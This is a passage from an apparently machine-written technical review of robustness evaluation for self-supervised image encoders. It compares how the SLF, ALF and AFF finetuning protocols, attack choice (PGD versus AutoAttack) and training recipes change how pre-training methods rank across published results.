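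Each of these scores includes a judgement about how much robust accuracy is worth relative to clean accuracy. The average weights the two equally, which amounts to assuming that half of all images are attacked. Under NRR, a robust point is worth (clean/robust)² clean points, or about 2.6 when clean accuracy is 80% and robust accuracy is 50%. The two scores can therefore rank methods differently. Under AFF, AdvCL with ImageNet leads DynACL by 66.62 to 66.19 on the average, but DynACL leads by 62.49 to 62.46 on NRR. The second margin is too small to mean much, but a reader who saw only one score might not realise that the order depends on the formula.

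Weighing accuracies against each other gets harder when there are more than two. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses two scores across six datasets and five kinds of test image. The sum score adds up all the accuracies. The Borda score ranks the classifiers on each dataset and kind of image, and gives each classifier points for how far it is from the bottom of each ranking. The size of a win doesn't affect the Borda score, so consistent classifiers do well on it, while one very large win can make up for several small losses in the sum. The benchmark includes two differently pre-trained versions of CoAtNet-2, a network that mixes convolution and attention. One has the higher Borda score, 2,127 to 2,116, but the lower sum, 18.74 to 18.87.

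For AFF, the most informative comparison is to finetune each encoder at several TRADES weights and plot its clean accuracy against its adversarial accuracy. If one encoder's curve is above the other's everywhere, we don't need to decide how much clean accuracy to give up for a gain in adversarial accuracy. If the curves cross, the plot shows where the preferred encoder changes. The same method works with a frozen encoder, since a linear head can also train with the TRADES loss. Expected robustness, which averages accuracy over attack sizes, measures something different because it describes only one classifier at a time.

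### How the trade-off depends on which weights train

The protocols train either the head alone or the whole model, but many finetuning methods train something in between. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) compared seven strategies on a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million images. They finetuned it on five datasets and tested it during training against PGD with a budget of 1/255, as often as every 50 updates at the start.

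Li and colleagues describe their work as a study of models before any defence, and they finetuned only on clean images. The study therefore has no equivalent of ALF or AFF. Its linear probing is SLF on a non-robust encoder, and none of the three protocols includes its other method, full finetuning on clean images. Its attack budget is an eighth of the usual one.

On Caltech256, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 updates for several strategies. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% around update 400, then fell to about 10%. Li and colleagues think the model first adapts its pre-trained features to the new task and then starts to rely on fragile ones. Stopping time therefore works somewhat like the TRADES weight, since stopping early keeps more robustness but gives lower clean accuracy.

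The tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy differed between datasets. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy stayed fairly stable while clean accuracy gained its last two points. On Caltech256 and the bird and dog datasets, robust accuracy fell sharply as clean accuracy gained its last ten points. Li and colleagues attribute this to the finer details that harder tasks require.

To compare strategies, they took the Pareto frontier of all the points that each one passed through during training and measured the area under it. A larger area means a better balance. The shares of trained weights come from the preprint of *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*:

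| Strategy | What trains | Share of weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | head | 0.01% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| (IA)³ | factors that rescale activations | 0.07% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Compacter | small inserted modules, compressed | 0.07% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| BitFit | bias terms | 0.13% | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
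| LoRA | low-rank changes to attention weights | 1.19% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapter | small inserted modules | 2.03% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full finetuning | everything | 100% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Li and colleagues conclude that BitFit suits simple tasks and that changing the attention layers, as Compacter does, suits complex ones. The table supports this only weakly. BitFit is within 0.01 of the best score on all five datasets, including the complex ones. Adapter and Compacter insert modules in the same places, yet their areas on Caltech256 are 0.21 and 0.34, so location can't fully explain the results. The number of trained weights may also matter, since the three best strategies on Caltech256 and on birds each train less than 0.2% of the weights.

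Linear probing did poorly on most datasets, which fits the earlier finding that a new head can't make up for a fragile encoder. The area is also a weak measure of how a fully trained classifier performs. It can't exceed the highest clean accuracy times the highest robust accuracy, so an early peak in robustness raises it even if that robustness later disappears.

Wang and colleagues studied the adversarial case. They finetuned three transformers, all pre-trained without attacks, on attacked CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. They compared training everything, training with LoRA, and training a selected set of less than 5% of the weights. To select the set, they ran one epoch of adversarial training and kept the weights with the largest accumulated gradients. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

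| Network | Everything | LoRA | Selected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.04% / 41.16% | 79.51% / 38.63% | 82.55% / 41.61% |
| ViT-S | 83.09% / 40.53% | 75.57% / 34.97% | 78.13% / 38.47% |
| Swin-B | 72.00% / 35.92% | 67.29% / 29.85% | 67.37% / 33.20% |

LoRA gave lower clean and adversarial accuracy than full finetuning for all three networks, so restricting the trained weights didn't trade one for the other. Luo and colleagues' self-supervised encoders also all scored lower on both measures with ALF than with AFF. When the training images are attacked, more freedom to change the encoder seems to improve both kinds of accuracy.

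The choice of weights mattered more than their number. On ViT-B, the selected weights reached 82.55% clean accuracy and 44.41% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 52.32% and 11.92% for a random set of the same size. Selecting only 1% of the weights still gave 81.51% clean accuracy and 40.82% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. ALF's lower scores on self-supervised encoders are therefore probably due more to where its trained weights are than to how few there are, since weights in the last layer can't change the features.

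## When does the choice of protocol change which pre-training method looks best?

Suppose encoder A scores higher than encoder B under SLF. B can overtake A under another protocol only if B's gain from the switch exceeds A's gain by more than A's original lead. So the order is most likely to change when that lead is small or when the new protocol helps B much more than A.

### Five encoders, two rankings

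In 2021, Fan and colleagues compared AdvCL with four other pre-training methods using a ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and AutoAttack:

| Pre-training | SLF robust | SLF rank | AFF robust | AFF rank | Gain from AFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCL | 42.57% | 1 | 49.77% | 1 | 7.20 |
| Supervised | 42.22% | 2 | 46.19% | 5 | 3.97 |
| ACL | 39.13% | 3 | 49.27% | 2 | 10.14 |
| RoCL | 28.38% | 4 | 47.88% | 4 | 19.50 |
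| AP-DPE | 16.07% | 5 | 48.13% | 3 | 32.06 |

Supervised pre-training drops from second place to last, and AP-DPE climbs from last to third. The gap between the best and worst encoders also shrinks from 26.5 points to 3.6.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every pair of methods and counts the pairs that keep the same order in both rankings (*C*) and the pairs that swap (*D*). For *n* methods,

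$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are exact opposites, and 0 when as many pairs swap as agree. Of the ten pairs that five methods make, six keep their order here and four swap, so tau is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. This agreement is weak, because a random shuffle of the five methods would match the SLF order at least this well 41% of the time.

Three of the four swapped pairs involve the supervised encoder, which beats ACL, RoCL and AP-DPE under SLF and loses to all three under AFF. Without it, five of the remaining six pairs keep their order and tau rises to 0.67. The fourth swap is between RoCL and AP-DPE. RoCL leads by 12.31 points under SLF and trails by 0.25 under AFF, and the AFF gap is no larger than the usual variation between reruns. These results show that a very large SLF lead can disappear under AFF, but not that AP-DPE is the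 better starting point for AFF.

Tau ignores the size of the differences between methods, and it depends on which methods are in the table. Adding a sixth method that came first under both protocols would raise tau from 0.2 to 0.47, even though the two rankings of the original five would differ as much as before.

Against AutoAttack, AdvCL comes first with both SLF and AFF, but only by 0.35 points with SLF and 0.50 with AFF. Against PGD, ACL beats it with AFF, by 52.82% to 52.77%.

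On CIFAR-100, Fan and colleagues got the same two rankings under AutoAttack, with scores from 4.17% to 19.78% for SLF and from 21.61% to 24.72% for AFF. This repetition makes chance a less likely explanation, although both sets of results come from one group using one type of network.

### Why the supervised encoder falls

As in Luo and colleagues' results in the previous section, the supervised encoder had already trained on the same labelled images and gained little from AFF. Its PGD score after AFF was 49.89%, barely above the 49.36% that Jiang and colleagues got from random weights with the same kind of finetuning. Supervised adversarial training seems to offer almost no benefit as a starting point for AFF on the same dataset.

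Under SLF, its earlier use of labels is a real advantage, because its features are already arranged around the ten classes.

SLF therefore comes closer to testing whether label-free training can replace adversarial training with labels, while AFF tests which encoder is the best starting point for someone who already has the labels and plans to run adversarial training anyway.

### Seven encoders and all three protocols

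The same comparison can include ALF for the 2023 results from Luo and colleagues, whose accuracies are all listed in the previous section. SLF and ALF rank the seven encoders in the same order, so tau is 1. Between SLF and AFF, 4 of the 21 encoder pairs change order, so tau is 0.62.

The supervised encoder again causes most of the disagreement. It ranks second under SLF and ALF but fifth under AFF, which accounts for three of the four swaps. In the fourth swap, DynACL overtakes DynACL++ by 0.23 points. Without the supervised encoder, 14 of 15 pairs keep their order and tau is 0.87.

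This suggests that freezing the encoder affects the ranking more than whether the head trains on clean or attacked images. Fan and colleagues' smaller comparison of SLF and ALF is consistent with this, since its four encoders also ranked in the same order under both.

But seven methods are too few to establish a general rule, especially when they are so closely related. Two are versions of AdvCL, two are versions of DynACL, and DynACL is built on ACL. Some margins are also tiny. ACL leads the CIFAR-10 version of AdvCL by only 0.16 points under SLF, and reversing that pair would lower tau from 1 to 0.90. Results on CIFAR-100 suggest that the perfect match may be specific to CIFAR-10.

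### When the two frozen-encoder protocols disagree

Yu, Lou and colleagues tested eight self-supervised encoders under all three protocols in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (2022). They wanted to fix a conflict in adversarial contrastive learning, which pulls the clean and attacked copies of an image together. The attack makes the attacked copy resemble other images, so pulling the clean copy towards it can make different images harder to tell apart.

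They tried two remedies. The first, "inferior positives", weakens the pull on the clean copy, so that the attacked copy does most of the moving. The other, "hard negatives", pushes two different images apart more strongly when their features are more alike, which mainly affects attacked copies that have drifted towards the wrong image. They added each remedy, and then both, to RoCL and AdvCL. These are the robust accuracies under 20-step PGD:

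| Pre-training | CIFAR-10: SLF | ALF | AFF | CIFAR-100: SLF | ALF | AFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 38.98% | 47.82% | 50.54% | 18.49% | 25.84% | 26.69% |
| RoCL, inferior positives | 41.46% | 50.08% | 50.29% | 21.34% | 30.33% | 27.84% |
| RoCL, hard negatives | 40.00% | 48.31% | 51.73% | 21.17% | 28.03% | 29.57% |
| RoCL, both | 42.96% | 50.90% | 52.95% | 22.54% | 29.22% | 29.92% |
| AdvCL | 51.00% | 52.38% | 53.35% | 27.99% | 28.29% | 29.48% |
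| AdvCL, inferior positives | 52.33% | 53.22% | 53.56% | 28.84% | 28.40% | 30.49% |
| AdvCL, hard negatives | 52.61% | 53.20% | 54.07% | 29.01% | 28.69% | 29.93% |
| AdvCL, both | 52.65% | 53.19% | 53.74% | 29.12% | 28.45% | 30.66% |

On CIFAR-10, every version of AdvCL beats every version of RoCL under all three protocols. A different version of AdvCL comes first under each protocol, but these wins mean little, as the winner's margin is 0.04 points under SLF and 0.02 under ALF. Another table in the same paper gives 52.96% instead of 52.61% for AdvCL with hard negatives under SLF, which would change the winner.

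The CIFAR-100 results are more surprising. RoCL with inferior positives is sixth under SLF, almost eight points behind the leader, but first under ALF. Under AFF, it drops to seventh. These are the values of tau for the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rankings:

| Comparison | SLF and ALF | SLF and AFF | ALF and AFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, CIFAR-10, five encoders | – | 0.20 | – |
| Fan and colleagues, CIFAR-100, five encoders | – | 0.20 | – |
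| Luo and colleagues, CIFAR-10, seven encoders | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Yu and colleagues, CIFAR-10, eight encoders | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Yu and colleagues, CIFAR-100, eight encoders | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.14 |

In the last row, the ALF ranking differs most from the other two, and the SLF ranking is much closer to the AFF ranking than to the ALF ranking. The two frozen-encoder protocols, SLF and ALF, therefore don't always give similar rankings.

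Switching from SLF to ALF raised robust accuracy by 6.7 to 9.0 points for the four RoCL encoders but changed it by less than 0.7 points in either direction for the AdvCL encoders. The likely reason is that the RoCL encoders have steadier features that a head trained on clean images underuses. They also had much higher clean accuracy under SLF (about 56% to 60%, compared with 48% to 51% for AdvCL), so the ALF head had more information to use.

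Clean accuracy makes the change in the practical recommendation clearer. Compare RoCL with inferior positives to AdvCL with both remedies, giving clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second:

| Protocol | RoCL, inferior positives | AdvCL, both |
|---|---|---|
| SLF | 59.30% / 21.34% | 50.59% / 29.12% |
| ALF | 54.49% / 30.33% | 45.72% / 28.45% |
| AFF | 52.39% / 27.84% | 58.70% / 30.66% |

Under SLF, the choice between RoCL and AdvCL depends on how much one values clean accuracy relative to robust accuracy. RoCL is better on both measures under ALF, and AdvCL is better on both under AFF.

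The ALF score for this RoCL encoder is a little suspicious, because AFF scored 2.49 points lower even though it could have left the encoder unchanged. The AFF recipe may have been a poor fit for this encoder. Leaving this encoder out raises the tau between SLF and ALF to 0.52, still far from the perfect agreement in Luo and colleagues' results.

Adding both remedies improved robust accuracy under every protocol, with gains of between 0.16 and 4.05 points in all 12 comparisons in the table. The evidence for inferior positives alone is weaker. On CIFAR-10, adding them to RoCL raised the SLF score by 2.48 points and the ALF score by 2.26, but lowered the AFF score by 0.25.

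### Moving to a new dataset

In the results so far, pre-training and finetuning used the same dataset. Fan and colleagues also pre-trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and finetuned on STL-10, a ten-class photograph dataset with only 5,000 labelled training images. These are the robust accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Pre-training | From CIFAR-10: SLF | AFF | From CIFAR-100: SLF | AFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
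| Supervised | 22.26% | 33.10% | 19.54% | 29.18% |
| RoCL | 18.65% | 29.40% | 12.39% | 27.55% |
| ACL | 25.29% | 32.50% | 21.75% | 28.68% |
| AdvCL | 25.74% | 34.70% | 20.86% | 30.51% |

When the encoder is both pre-trained and finetuned on CIFAR-10, supervised pre-training beats ACL under SLF but loses to it under AFF. Both results reverse when the encoder is finetuned on STL-10, whichever dataset it was pre-trained on.

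The explanation based on labels fits these results fairly well. AFF raised the supervised encoder's score by only 3.97 points on CIFAR-10, where pre-training had already used the same images and labels. On transfer from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, where the images are new, AFF raised its score by 10.84 points, compared with 7.21 for ACL. Nine of STL-10's ten classes also appear in CIFAR-10, so finetuning mostly gives the encoder new images of classes from pre-training.

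Under AFF, the supervised encoder leads ACL by only 0.60 points when pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.50 when pre-trained on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 lead is only 0.02 points under PGD. ACL's lead under SLF has better support. Fan and colleagues also pre-trained on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), and under SLF, ACL had higher PGD accuracy than supervised pre-training in all four transfers to STL-10.

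The choice of protocol can change which method ranks first. With pre-training on CIFAR-100, ACL's robust accuracy is 0.89 points higher than AdvCL's under standard linear finetuning (SLF), but 1.83 points lower under adversarial full finetuning (AFF). It is questionable whether ACL is the better method even under SLF, because its clean accuracy there is 4.80 points lower than AdvCL's.

Addepalli and colleagues ran similar transfers with the larger WideResNet-34-10. They tested SLF with AutoAttack but AFF with GAMA, so the scores in the two kinds of column are not directly comparable. After AFF they also fitted a linear probe before scoring, an extra step that the usual protocol doesn't include. Their robust accuracies on STL-10 were:

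| Pre-training | From CIFAR-10: SLF, AutoAttack | AFF, GAMA | From CIFAR-100: SLF, AutoAttack | AFF, GAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (TRADES) | 30.49% | 32.78% | 11.26% | 31.01% |
| DeACL | 28.43% | 28.34% | 13.49% | 30.00% |
| ProFeAT | 31.65% | 36.04% | 19.46% | 31.23% |

After pre-training on CIFAR-10, the methods rank in the same order under standard linear finetuning (SLF) and adversarial full finetuning (AFF). After pre-training on CIFAR-100, DeACL beats supervised pre-training by 2.23 points under SLF but trails it by 1.01 under AFF. ProFeAT is first in every column, but its lead over supervised pre-training on CIFAR-100 drops from 8.20 points under SLF to 0.22 under AFF.

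The different attacks probably don't explain DeACL's change in rank. Addepalli and colleagues used both attacks on CIFAR-100 classifiers. DeACL scored 0.74 points higher under GAMA than under AutoAttack, while the supervised encoder scored only 0.10 points higher. If the same holds on STL-10, using AutoAttack throughout would widen the supervised encoder's lead under AFF. ProFeAT's 0.22-point lead is less secure, because ProFeAT scored 0.52 points higher under GAMA than under AutoAttack.

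They also ran AFF on Caltech-101, a small dataset of everyday objects. ProFeAT again ranked first, supervised pre-training second and DeACL third with both pre-training datasets, so the AFF ranking was the same in all four of their transfers.

Changing the network can affect the ranking of methods as much as changing the protocol. Under SLF with a ResNet-18, DeACL beat supervised pre-training by 8.45 points when the pre-training data was CIFAR-10 and trailed it by 3.29 points when it was CIFAR-100. Both results reversed with the WideResNet, where DeACL trailed by 2.06 points with CIFAR-10 and led by 2.23 with CIFAR-100. A ranking on a small network is therefore weak evidence of the ranking on a larger one, even under the same protocol.

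### Opposite conclusions from the same encoders

A researcher who ran only SLF could have drawn quite different conclusions from one who ran only AFF. All the margins below are in points of robust accuracy:

| Question | Answer from SLF | Answer from AFF |
|---|---|---|
| How many self-supervised encoders beat the supervised one on CIFAR-10? (Fan and colleagues) | One of four, by 0.35 | All four, by 1.69 to 3.58 |
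| The same question with newer methods (Luo and colleagues) | One of six, by 0.23 | Four of six, by 0.50 to 1.58 |
| Is AP-DPE better than supervised pre-training on CIFAR-10? (Fan and colleagues) | No, it is 26.15 behind | Yes, it is 1.94 ahead |
| Does adding the pseudo-label stage improve DynACL? (Luo and colleagues) | Yes, by 1.42 | No, the score falls by 0.23 |
| Is ACL better than supervised pre-training from CIFAR-10 to STL-10? (Fan and colleagues) | Yes, by 3.03 | No, it is 0.60 behind |
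| Is DeACL better than supervised pre-training from CIFAR-100 to STL-10, with a WideResNet? (Addepalli and colleagues) | Yes, by 2.23 | No, it is 1.01 behind |

Whether self-supervised pre-training beats supervised pre-training therefore depends on the protocol. On CIFAR-10, SLF results suggest that only the best self-supervised methods match supervised adversarial training, while AFF results suggest that most self-supervised methods are better starting points. Luo and colleagues' ALF results support the SLF answer, since only DynACL++ beat the supervised encoder, by 0.95 points.

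Some answers in the table are more reliable than others. AP-DPE's SLF deficit is far too large to be chance, but a rerun could easily reverse the AFF difference used to judge DynACL's pseudo-label stage. It would be more accurate to say that this stage helps under SLF and makes little difference under AFF.

### A related pattern in encoders pre-trained without attacks

The seven self-supervised encoders that Çağatan and colleagues studied in 2025 show a similar dependence on finetuning. However, all the encoders, including the supervised one, were ordinary ResNet-50s pre-trained on ImageNet without attacks. Linear evaluation trained a head on clean images, as SLF does, and full finetuning also used clean images, so the study has no ALF or AFF results.

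Çağatan and colleagues used attacks that compute a separate change for each image, and universal attacks that add the same change to every image. With a frozen encoder, the supervised model averaged 31.2% accuracy under attack across the transfer datasets. The self-supervised averages ranged from 32.4% for SwAV, which learns by grouping images into clusters, to 40.3% for MoCoV3, a contrastive method. The self-supervised models' advantage narrowed considerably after finetuning.

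They also used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether the models that lost the most accuracy under attack on ImageNet also lost the most on the new datasets. Like tau, it is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. For per-image attacks, the correlation was 0.79 with linear evaluation but only 0.12 after finetuning. For universal attacks, it was 0.83 with linear evaluation and 0.88 after finetuning. They think universal attacks exploit weaknesses that remain after finetuning, while weaknesses to per-image attacks depend more on how the finetuning goes. These correlations are rough estimates because they come from only eight models, but the drop from 0.79 to 0.12 is large.

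One of their smaller experiments gives a much more extreme result. They attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with the one-step FGSM attack and measured these accuracies:

| Pre-training | Linear evaluation | Full finetuning on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 42.8% | 62.3% |
| SimCLR | 37.9% | 67.3% |
| Barlow Twins | 33.0% | 66.9% |
| MoCoV3 | 33.0% | 72.0% |
| VICReg | 33.0% | 68.6% |
| BYOL | 31.0% | 67.0% |
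| DINO | 27.6% | 77.8% |
| SwAV | 19.4% | 79.9% |

The two rankings are close to opposites. Three encoders tie under linear evaluation, and of the 25 pairs without a tie, 21 swap order. The supervised encoder drops from first to last, while SwAV moves from last to first. On CIFAR-100, the supervised encoder falls only from first to third.

The supervised encoder ranks first here but last in the average over many attacks and datasets, even though both results come from linear evaluation. FGSM is a weak attack, so classifiers that score well against it after finetuning may still fail against PGD. The experiment is good evidence that finetuning can change how encoders rank, but it doesn't reliably show which one is most robust.

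## How much of a score comes from the attack and the recipe?

Two papers can apply the same protocol to the same encoder and report different scores because the protocol doesn't specify the test attack, the training settings or which version of the classifier to score. These choices sometimes affect the score more than the pre-training method does.

### PGD and AutoAttack can pick different winners

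Addepalli and colleagues compared DeACL with their own method, ProFeAT, under SLF. They attacked every classifier with both 20-step PGD and AutoAttack:

| Network and dataset | PGD: DeACL | PGD: ProFeAT | AutoAttack: DeACL | AutoAttack: ProFeAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 52.97% | 49.55% | 48.15% | 47.02% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 30.92% | 27.95% | 21.91% | 22.61% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 57.09% | 54.50% | 48.85% | 51.95% |
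| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 32.66% | 31.96% | 23.82% | 26.81% |

With the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, DeACL is 2.59 points ahead under PGD but 3.10 points behind under AutoAttack. The higher-scoring method changes with the attack in three of the four rows. The scores are averages over three runs with standard deviations of at most 0.21 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the changes.

When the two attacks give different scores, AutoAttack's is more accurate, because every attack gives only an upper bound on robustness and the lowest bound is closest to the true value.

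PGD can also hide a difference between models. Zhang and colleagues, who developed DeACL, trained students from several self-supervised teachers. The Barlow Twins and VICReg students differed by 0.09 points under PGD but by 2.34 under AutoAttack.

Even "PGD" can mean different attacks. When Jiang and colleagues ran the official TRADES code on a WideResNet, they measured about one point less robust accuracy than the TRADES paper had reported. They attribute the gap to their PGD attack starting from random points inside the budget, which makes it stronger.

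### Why PGD overestimates some encoders

The proposed cause is gradient masking. Training is meant to defeat PGD by removing adversarial examples, but it can also do so by changing the loss surface so that the gradient no longer leads PGD to them. The examples then still exist, and a better search finds them.

Addepalli and colleagues use the difference between the PGD and AutoAttack scores as a check for masking. These are the differences on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, calculated from the scores of Fan and colleagues and, for DeACL, Zhang and colleagues:

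| Pre-training | PGD minus AutoAttack, SLF | PGD minus AutoAttack, AFF |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 2.18 | 3.70 |
| AP-DPE | 2.15 | 3.39 |
| ACL | 3.74 | 3.55 |
| AdvCL | 7.88 | 3.00 |
| DeACL | 8.64 | 3.79 |
| RoCL | 11.16 | 3.47 |

The differences vary widely under SLF, so the choice of attack can easily change the encoders' ranking. Under AFF, the differences are all between 3.00 and 3.79 points. Finetuning the encoder on attacked images probably replaces whatever made PGD unreliable.

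Fan and colleagues tested AdvCL for masking by increasing PGD's budget and number of steps, and AdvCL stayed ahead of the other methods at every setting. That test isn't strong enough, because every attack was a form of PGD. Under SLF on CIFAR-10, AdvCL leads the supervised encoder by 6.05 points with PGD but by only 0.35 with AutoAttack.

On CIFAR-100 with the WideResNet, Addepalli and colleagues report a difference of 5.15 points for ProFeAT and 2.84 for DynACL++. This doesn't quite support their claim that ProFeAT shows less masking than all other baselines in every setting. ProFeAT does have a much smaller difference than DeACL, which is the comparison that matters most for their argument.

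A large difference is a warning sign of masking rather than proof, because AutoAttack combines several attacks and would usually beat a single one even on a smooth loss surface. In *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran individual attacks on an ACL encoder with an SLF head. Robust accuracy was 39.27% under the strongest single attack and 37.39% under AutoAttack.

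Their results also suggest a more direct test for masking, which is to compare gradient-based attacks with Square Attack. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so masking shouldn't hinder it. It left ACL with 48.98% accuracy, almost ten points more than the best gradient-based attack did, so ACL's gradients are still useful to an attacker. Running the same comparison on AdvCL or DeACL would show whether masking explains their larger differences.

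### AdvCL's vanishing gain from ALF

In Fan and colleagues' tests, switching AdvCL from SLF to ALF raised robust accuracy under PGD by 1.56 points. When Luo and colleagues tested the same version of AdvCL with AutoAttack, the same switch lowered robust accuracy by 0.03 points.

The attack is the most likely reason. The two groups used different learning rates, but their ALF heads reached almost the same clean accuracy (79.39% and 79.41%), so the heads were probably similar. ALF trains the head on PGD attacks, and the head may have learned to resist those attacks without becoming harder to fool in general.

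This doesn't happen with every encoder. ACL gained 2.53 points from ALF under PGD and 3.29 under AutoAttack.

### One encoder with two sets of normalisation statistics

ACL's network uses batch normalisation, which rescales each channel of features inside the network:

$$h' = a\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + b$$

Here μ and σ are the channel's average and standard deviation over many images, and *a* and *b* are trained weights. ACL's separate settings for clean and attacked images are two sets of these values, used with the same convolution weights.

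Jiang and colleagues trained linear heads on the frozen encoder with each set. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy:

| Normalisation set | SLF | ALF |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.02% / 0.20% | 82.63% / 0.28% |
| Adversarial | 79.76% / 30.31% | 74.22% / 44.22% |

With the clean set of normalisation values, the encoder behaves almost exactly like ordinary SimCLR, which reached 91.25% clean and 0.63% robust accuracy in Kim and colleagues' tests. This is expected, because ACL's pre-training uses the clean set only for clean images, so that path through the network is never trained against attacks. The shared convolution weights probably compute both robust and fragile features, and the normalisation values determine how strongly each one reaches the head.

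An ACL score therefore means little without the name of the set that was loaded. With the wrong set, a moderately robust encoder becomes very accurate but has no robustness.

The choice also matters during finetuning. Luo and colleagues used the same AFF recipe for all methods, except that for DynACL and DynACL++ they passed the clean images through the clean set when generating attacks. DynACL's 1.08-point lead over ACL under AFF was therefore measured with slightly different recipes.

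Naming the set still doesn't determine the score. Under PGD, Jiang and colleagues report an SLF score of 30.31% for ACL, far below the 42.87% that Fan and colleagues measured. Their ALF results are much closer, at 44.22% and 45.40%. When Xu and colleagues trained a clean head on ACL's released weights, it scored 37.39% even under the stronger AutoAttack, so the encoder probably doesn't explain Jiang and colleagues' low SLF score.

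One possible cause is that deep learning software normally updates the stored μ and σ whenever a network runs in training mode, even if its weights are frozen. Training an SLF head this way would move the adversarial set's averages towards those of clean images, while ALF would leave them roughly unchanged. This is a guess, but it fits the pattern. Anyone running a frozen-encoder protocol should check that the averages stay fixed too.

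### The same method in different papers

Three papers give AutoAttack results for overlapping sets of methods, all with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Pre-training | SLF: Fan and colleagues | SLF: Luo and colleagues | SLF: Xu and colleagues | AFF: Fan and colleagues | AFF: Luo and colleagues | AFF: Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 42.22% | 46.23% | – | 46.19% | 48.96% | – |
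| RoCL | 28.38% | 26.12% | – | 47.88% | 45.02% | – |
| ACL | 39.13% | 37.62% | 37.39% | 49.27% | 49.46% | 49.42% |
| DynACL | – | 45.04% | 45.05% | – | 50.54% | 50.52% |

The DeACL paper by Zhang and colleagues gives a third SLF score for RoCL, 23.38%, which is almost certainly a copying error. The paper's PGD score, clean accuracy and all three CIFAR-100 scores for RoCL match Fan and colleagues' figures exactly, and only one digit of the AutoAttack score differs. RoCL's AFF score on CIFAR-100 has a similar slip, with 22.28% in place of 22.38%. Addepalli and colleagues took their ResNet-18 figures for older methods from the DeACL paper, so the wrong SLF score appears there too. The error makes the gap between RoCL's PGD and AutoAttack scores look like 16 points instead of 11.

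The supervised baseline varies more than any other method in the table, so the field's most prominent claims, that self-supervised methods beat supervised training, can depend on how well somebody tuned the supervised baseline. AdvCL's 42.57% beats Fan and colleagues' supervised encoder by 0.35 points but would trail Luo and colleagues' by 3.66. DynACL++, at 46.46%, beats Luo and colleagues' supervised encoder by 0.23 points but would trail that of Addepalli and colleagues, who trained with TRADES and measured 47.60%.

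DeACL has the same problem. Its developers reported 45.31%, while Addepalli and colleagues got 48.15% when they reran it with their own teacher. To their credit, Addepalli and colleagues report both figures. ProFeAT's 47.02% falls between them.

How large are these differences next to the gaps that decide rankings? Under AFF, the leading methods are very close:

- AdvCL leads ACL by 0.50 points in Fan and colleagues' tests.
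- DynACL leads AdvCL by 0.57 points in Luo and colleagues' tests, with AdvCL using its ImageNet model.
- DeACL leads AdvCL by 0.62 points in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

The scores for RoCL and the supervised encoder each differ by almost three points between papers, about five times these gaps. The AFF scores for ACL and DynACL are much more stable, agreeing to within 0.2 points. A half-point lead can therefore be meaningful when one group runs both methods with the same recipe, but means very little when the scores come from different papers.

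Repeated runs within one group vary far less. Xu and colleagues repeated each finetuning three times and found standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.08 points for AFF on CIFAR-10, and up to 0.29 on CIFAR-100. These figures underestimate the total variation because every repeat started from the same pre-trained weights, but they still help in judging very small gains. Xu and colleagues' method adds adversarial invariant regularisation (AIR), a penalty that discourages features from depending on how an image was cropped or recoloured. It raised DynACL's AFF score on CIFAR-10 from 50.52% to 50.60%, a gain no larger than the variation between runs.

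### Choosing which version to score

Fan and colleagues scored the best version of a classifier, while Luo and colleagues scored the last one. Scoring the best version gives a higher number even when the classifier isn't improving. Suppose robust accuracy has levelled off and fluctuates from epoch to epoch with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The highest of 25 independent scores is then on average about two standard deviations, or 0.6 points, higher than the true level, and that difference is as large as the AFF gaps above.

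The real effect is probably smaller, since successive epochs produce similar models and scores vary less after the learning rate falls. Jiang and colleagues used separate held-out images to pick the version, which removes most of the bias because a lucky score on those images doesn't carry over to the test set.

Scoring the last version avoids this bias but penalizes methods that overfit. When Luo and colleagues extended supervised adversarial training far beyond its usual length, its robust accuracy on test images eventually fell by 12 points, while DynACL's kept rising for 2,000 epochs. The supervised baseline's score therefore depends heavily on when training stops, so a fair comparison has to stop it at a sensible time.

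### Extra data and pre-training settings

When Luo and colleagues replaced the ImageNet model used to produce AdvCL's pseudo-labels with one trained only on CIFAR-10, AdvCL's SLF score under AutoAttack fell from 42.57% to 37.46%.

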